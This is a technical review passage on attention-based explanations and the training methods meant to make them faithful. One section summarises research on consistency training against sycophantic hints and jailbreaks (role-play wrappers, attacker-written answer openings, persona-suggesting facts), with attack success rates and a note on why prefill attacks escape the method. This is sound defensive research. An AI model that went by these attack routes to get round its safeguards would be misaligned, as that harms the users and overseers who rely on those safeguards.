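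Take an invented review in which only the words "superb" and "overlong" matter, with two numbers per word. The output layer multiplies the first number by 0.6 and the second by −0.2, adds the results and applies the logistic function. If the encoder keeps the words apart, "superb" might be (5, 0) and "overlong" (0, 5). If it mixes them, they might become (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are just as long but point in almost the same direction. The table shows what happens when the weights on the two words change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9:

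| Vectors | Cosine between them | Average before | Average after | Probability of a positive review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 0 | (4.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 4.5) | 0.93, then 0.35 |
| Nearly parallel | 0.96 | (3.9, 3.1) | (3.1, 3.9) | 0.85, then 0.75 |

With distinct vectors, reversing the weights reverses the verdict. With nearly parallel vectors, the review stays positive whichever word gets the attention.

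The effect of attention also depends on the output layer. If the layer subtracted the second number from the first, reversing the weights on the nearly parallel vectors would change the probability from 0.69 to 0.31. If it added the two numbers, the distinct vectors would both score 5, and changing the weights would have no effect. So parallel vectors make it likely that attention hardly matters, but they don't guarantee it.

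Mohankumar and colleagues measure how parallel the vectors are using conicity, the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text. For n perpendicular vectors of equal length, conicity is 1/√n, or about 0.07 for an IMDB review of 179 words. The measured conicity was 0.69 for IMDB and ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 datasets.

They tried two remedies. One changes the recurrent network so that each new vector loses the part that points along the sum of the earlier ones. If the earlier sum is (3, 4) and the new vector is (4, 3), this leaves (1.12, −0.84), which is perpendicular to (3, 4). The other remedy, diversity training, adds conicity to the ordinary loss, multiplied by 0.5 on most datasets. These are some of the results for ordinary and diversity training:

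| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Conicity | Correlation of attention with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6, then 95.4 | 0.53, then 0.06 | 0.55, then 0.79 |
| IMDB | 89.5, then 88.5 | 0.69, then 0.08 | 0.80, then 0.89 |
| Diabetes | 92.3, then 92.0 | 0.61, then 0.08 | 0.65, then 0.76 |
| Paraphrased questions | 78.7, then 78.4 | 0.59, then 0.04 | 0.19, then 0.58 |
| CNN questions | 63.1, then 58.2 | 0.45, then 0.06 | 0.58, then 0.75 |
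| SNLI | 78.2, then 77.0 | 0.56, then 0.12 | 0.58, then 0.51 |

The correlation rose on every dataset except SNLI, usually with a small loss of accuracy, although accuracy on CNN questions fell by nearly five points.

These correlations are Pearson's r, which compares the sizes of the scores. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which compares only their order. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) uses a seven-word sentence to show how much this matters. Two methods give "great" by far the highest score but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Kendall's τ between their scores is −0.43, but Pearson's r is 0.99. The choice of measure may therefore explain much of the gap between the 0.80 reported here for ordinary attention on IMDB and the 0.37 that Jain and Wallace found.

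Mohankumar and colleagues also ran Serrano and Smith's decision-flip test. On several datasets, decisions flipped much sooner after diversity training, but they still flipped late in paraphrase detection, where a model needs most of the sentence. Shuffling the weights also changed the output more after this training. That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the loss spreads the vectors apart, which makes their average more sensitive to any change in the weights. The correlation with gradients is stronger evidence because the loss doesn't directly reward it.

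Another test used a generator trained to pick a short set of words from which the model could still predict well. On IMDB, the share of attention on these words rose from 47 to 76 per cent, although the set shrank from 22 to 17 per cent of the text. On Amazon reviews, the share rose from 35 to 40 per cent, but the set grew from 16 to 24 per cent of the text, so attention became less concentrated on the chosen words relative to the size of the set.

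With diversity training, the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent, and annotators preferred the resulting heatmaps for 72 per cent of the Yelp reviews in the sample. These results are evidence that the heatmaps are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful.

Tutek and Šnajder's method, now usually called tying, has a similar purpose. It penalizes moving a vector far from its word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) discusses the two methods together as attempts to repair attention. Tutek and Šnajder call their method "by no means foolproof" and warn that a single bad explanation could have consequences when people base decisions on it.

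### Multiplying attention by a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the encoder's vectors alone and add a learned score for every word in the vocabulary. The score s is the same wherever the word appears, so it contains no information from neighbouring words. The model then computes

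c = Σ_i α_i s_i h_i

where h_i is the encoder's vector at position i. They call this task-scaling and test three versions of it with two kinds of attention, five encoders and five datasets.

Their erasure test deletes words from the input, which is harder to pass than Serrano and Smith's removal of weights. They use Serrano and Smith's rankings by attention, by gradient and by the product of the two. The table gives averages for the simplest version of task-scaling, as percentages:

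| Ranking | Kind of attention | Decisions flipped by removing the top word: without scaling, with scaling | Words removed before a flip: without scaling, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Additive | 8.4, 7.3 | 44, 39 |
| Attention | Dot-product | 5.4, 4.3 | 60, 52 |
| Gradient | Additive | 8.2, 10.2 | 36, 21 |
| Gradient | Dot-product | 6.9, 10.9 | 42, 22 |
| Product | Additive | 11.7, 14.0 | 32, 17 |
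| Product | Dot-product | 8.2, 11.8 | 41, 21 |

With scaling, the rankings that use gradients clearly improved on both measures. Attention alone became worse at finding the most important word and only slightly better at ranking the rest.

The formula suggests why. The scaled model multiplies each word's vector by α × s before adding it to the sum, but a heatmap of α shows only the first factor. For example, if "the" has an attention weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.1, its multiplier is 0.05, while "awful", with a weight of 0.3 and a score of 2, has a multiplier of 0.6. The heatmap shades "the" darker, although the multiplier for "awful" is twelve times as large. The gradient with respect to α contains s as a factor, so rankings that use the gradient also reflect s.

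The scaled models may also change their decisions more easily. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that when words were ranked in other ways, such as by integrated gradients, it usually took fewer removals to change a decision in the scaled models too. A change in the models would explain this at least as well as an improvement in attention. Removing random words from both models' inputs would show how much of the gain comes from decisions being easier to change.

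The method reduces accuracy only slightly. With the simplest version, average F1 fell by at most 0.02 for every combination of encoder, attention and dataset. The practical gain for long texts is also large. On hospital records averaging 2,180 words, with ranking by the product, the decision flipped after about 44 removals instead of 220. But getting this benefit requires replacing the attention heatmap with one that uses gradients.

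### Rewarding a translator for depending on its attention

Machine translation systems can often guess the next word from the words already written, with little help from attention. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) altered the attention of a German–English system and found that it still produced 68 per cent of the function words and 21 per cent of the content words.

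Two years later, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, trained against this directly. They alter the attention in three ways: setting the largest weight to zero, making all the weights equal, and shuffling them so that a different word comes out on top. Their faithfulness score is the share of output words that change under the alterations. Because this score jumps whenever a word changes, training can't use it as a loss. The loss they add instead is

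log p(ŷ | x, altered attention)

where ŷ is the word the model would normally write for the source sentence x. Minimising it makes that word less likely when the attention is wrong. They cap the reward at 2.5, so there is nothing further to gain once the word's probability falls below e^−2.5, or about 0.08. Training with this loss from the start worked poorly, so they add it after the system has learned to translate.

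The systems are recurrent, with a single attention head. These are the percentages of words that change under all three alterations:

| Training | Czech–English: content words | Czech–English: function words | German–English: content words | German–English: function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 33 | 76 | 32 |
| With the faithfulness loss | 89 | 82 | 89 | 86 |
| With a penalty for spread-out attention | 73 | 33 | 76 | 33 |

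Translation quality did not decline. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 19.7 to 20.4 for Czech and from 24.9 to 25.2 for German. The ordinary systems had received extra training steps to make the comparison fair.

The penalty in the last row of the table roughly halved the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how spread out they are, but did not make the output depend more on them. The systems trained with the faithfulness loss had slightly less concentrated attention than the ordinary ones. These results are relevant to Hsu and colleagues' agreement loss, which also rewards sharp attention. If an agreement loss only sharpens attention, there is little reason to expect it to produce better explanations.

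The main weakness is that the faithfulness loss trains on the same alterations that the test uses, though some of the effect carried over to other alterations. Training only on zeroing the largest weight raised the share of Czech–English function words that changed under equal weights from 48 to 87 per cent. Training only on equal weights had little effect on the zeroing test, where the share of content words that changed rose from 83 to 84 per cent.

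A system could also pass all three tests without attending to the right words. The loss only rewards making the original word unlikely when the attention is altered, so the decoder could learn to recognise an unusual average and avoid its first choice. Deleting source words and comparing the effects would address the separate question of whether the most attended source word determined the translation. Moradi and colleagues do show convincingly that training can make a decoder depend more on its attention, even for words that it could previously guess from context.

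### When explanation methods agree

Jain and Wallace expected a faithful explanation to agree with other measures of importance. Jukić and colleagues tested whether the remedies for attention also make the other measures agree with one another. They trained a recurrent classifier and DistilBERT with the conicity penalty or with tying, and compared four gradient-based and related methods on each trained model. Attention was not among the methods. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over all pairs of methods:

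| Dataset | Recurrent: ordinary | Recurrent: conicity | Recurrent: tying | DistilBERT: ordinary | DistilBERT: conicity | DistilBERT: tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Question types | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

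Tying raised agreement in all eight cases, and the conicity penalty raised it in five. F1 fell by at most 0.03, partly because the experiments used the strongest penalty that kept the drop on validation data within three points.

They take this as a sign that unfaithful attention and disagreement between methods both arise because vectors no longer represent particular words. But they ran no erasure test, so they didn't measure whether faithfulness rose in the same models. The evidence that it did comes from the earlier papers on conicity and tying, and it doesn't fully match the results here. On IMDB, Mohankumar and colleagues found that the conicity penalty brought attention closer to gradients, whereas here the same penalty lowered agreement among the other methods from 0.72 to 0.64. Agreement and faithfulness may well tend to rise together, but these results don't show that either guarantees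 the other.

Methods can also agree closely because they work in similar ways. In the recurrent models, two of the four methods, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, correlated at 1.00 on every dataset, as expected, since Deep-SHAP is built on DeepLIFT. If DeepLIFT were wrong, Deep-SHAP would be wrong in the same way. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that judging methods by agreement assumes that most of them are close to the truth, which nobody can check.

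Low agreement can mislead as well. They found that methods agreed least on the texts that the model learned to classify easily. Their explanation is that such texts contain many signs of the right answer, so changing any one word hardly affects the output and the methods have little to measure. Redundant evidence causes the same problem for erasure tests.

### Matching attention across versions of a prompt

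Language models often give a worse answer when the user adds "I think it's (B)" to a question or wraps a harmful request in a role-play. To address this, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use an agreement loss to train a model to attend in the same way with and without the added text. The loss compares the model's attention on two prompts, rather than its word-level attention with its selection of sentences.

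The plain prompt runs through the original model, and the altered prompt runs through the model being trained. For every layer, head and shared token, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sets of attention weights. The original model's attention on the plain prompt is a fixed target, so training can lower the loss only by changing attention on the altered prompt.

Gautam and colleagues compared seven candidate losses over 5,000 training steps:

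- Two use squared differences between attention weights, either for each head or averaged over heads.
- Two use JSD, one of them with an extra term for the added text.
- One compares the outputs of the attention layers.
- One uses the entropy of the weights.
- One combines KL divergence between weights with differences between the model's internal vectors.

The losses differed in size by four to five orders of magnitude, with squared differences in the hundreds and JSD near 0.01. The loss on attention outputs was the least stable, growing exponentially in later layers. JSD fell most smoothly and was about the same size in every layer.

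The stability comes from JSD staying finite when attention weights are exactly zero, whereas KL divergence can be infinite. Language models produce many such zeros because masking prevents a token from attending to later ones. A smaller loss isn't better in itself, since multiplying any loss by a constant changes its size. The comparison used only training curves, so it shows that JSD is easy to train with, not that it improves behaviour more than the other six.

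The effect of the JSD version on behaviour depended on the problem. All the numbers in this table are percentages, and lower is better:

| Problem | What the number measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints at a wrong answer | Effect of the hint, relative to the original model | 100 | 1.9 |
| Jailbreaks, ClearHarm requests | Successful attacks | 35 | 27 |
| Jailbreaks, WildJailbreak requests | Successful attacks | 23 | 25 |
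| Facts that suggest a harmful persona | Answers that adopt the persona | 93 | 49 |
| Answers that the attacker begins | Extra compliance | 44 | 41 |
| Twenty rejections in a row | Replies showing high distress | 62 | 85 |

The first three rows are averages over five models, whose results differed widely. On ClearHarm, the attack success rate fell from 49 to 24 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but rose from 6 to 27 per cent for a small Qwen model that had refused nearly everything.

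When the attacker writes the first words of the answer, the loss has almost nothing to correct. The prompt's tokens can't attend to words that come after them, so their attention is identical with or without the attack, and the attack still works. In the frustration test, the problem comes from a long conversation in which the user keeps rejecting the answer. The plain prompt contains only the original question, so most of the conversation has nothing to be matched with.

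Gautam and colleagues found that harmful wrappers drew about the same amount of attention whether the model complied or refused, so a heatmap of this attention would not show which requests succeeded. This went against their initial suspicion that jailbreaks work by drawing attention to the added text. Switching off selected heads did reduce compliance, which fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that some heads matter far more than others.

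The large drop in the effect of hints therefore isn't evidence that attention became a better explanation. Training attention also changed the vectors that pass between layers, and losses on those vectors and on the feed-forward layers changed the model in similar directions. On questions that only the trained model had answered correctly, copying a single middle-layer vector from a model trained with one of these three losses into the original model recovered 78 per cent of the trained model's accuracy gain.

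### Training with and without an agreement loss

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, show a good way to test an agreement loss, although they worked with image classifiers and gradient-based explanations instead of attention. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually revealed the right label. Then they trained classifiers with and without losses that pull the explanation towards the clothing, and measured the explanations and the classifiers' behaviour separately.

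The losses raised the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. When the shortcut no longer predicted the label, accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Scores on a removal test of faithfulness did not rise reliably. Training on pictures with everything but the clothing removed raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but with one strong background shortcut it lowered the removal scores of all six explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues note that an explanation highlighting the coloured square can be perfectly faithful if the model relies on the square. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether a model uses the right evidence and whether its explanation accurately shows the evidence it uses.

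Testing an agreement loss between word-level and sentence-level attention requires two versions of the same system, one trained with the loss and one without. Both need the same number of training steps and the same weights on all other losses. Training each version with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. A third version, trained with a penalty on spread-out attention like Moradi and colleagues' model, would show whether sharper attention alone accounts for any difference.

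The erasure test then removes the words with the most attention, or the sentences with the highest scores, and measures the fall in the probability of the original output. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness in this way for language models and notes that a negative score, where the model becomes more confident without its supposedly important inputs, suggests an unfaithful explanation. To allow for fragile models, one should subtract the effect of removing the same number of random inputs. In this invented example, the subtraction changes the conclusion:

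| Training | Fall in probability, top inputs removed | Fall in probability, random inputs removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agreement loss | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| With the agreement loss | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

After training with the loss, removing any input has a larger effect, and the advantage of the top inputs over the others has shrunk. So the larger effect of removing the top inputs doesn't by itself show that attention has become more faithful.

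For a summariser, the test should score the summary that each version originally wrote. It must also remove the same number of sentences for both versions, such as the three with the highest scores. Removing every sentence above 0.5 would favour a selector that the loss had taught to give more sentences high scores. For news, the random sentences should come from similar positions in the article, because the opening usually matters most. The sentences must be removed before the encoder reads the text, or their content will remain in the vectors of neighbouring sentences.

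Training can also lower the attention weights on inputs that a model still uses. The test should therefore remove the least attended inputs as well, since removing them should have little effect if the weights are faithful.

Another test is to keep the text intact and change the attention weights by the same JSD in the versions trained with and without the loss. If the output changes more in the version trained with the loss, that version depends more on its attention. This test can't replace erasure, because it doesn't show that the weights rank the inputs correctly. Moradi and colleagues' loss could produce the same result without a correct ranking. Comparing the two versions on the system's usual scores, such as ROUGE, then shows how much performance drops, if at all, when faithfulness improves.

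Hsu and colleagues already trained their summariser with and without the agreement loss, so testing that system would mostly require new measurements. Adding the loss sharply reduced the inconsistency rate. If it also increased the difference in effect between removing top-scored sentences and removing random ones, the sentence scores would have become a better guide to what the summary depends on. If that difference stayed the same, the loss would have made the two levels of attention agree without making either a better explanation.
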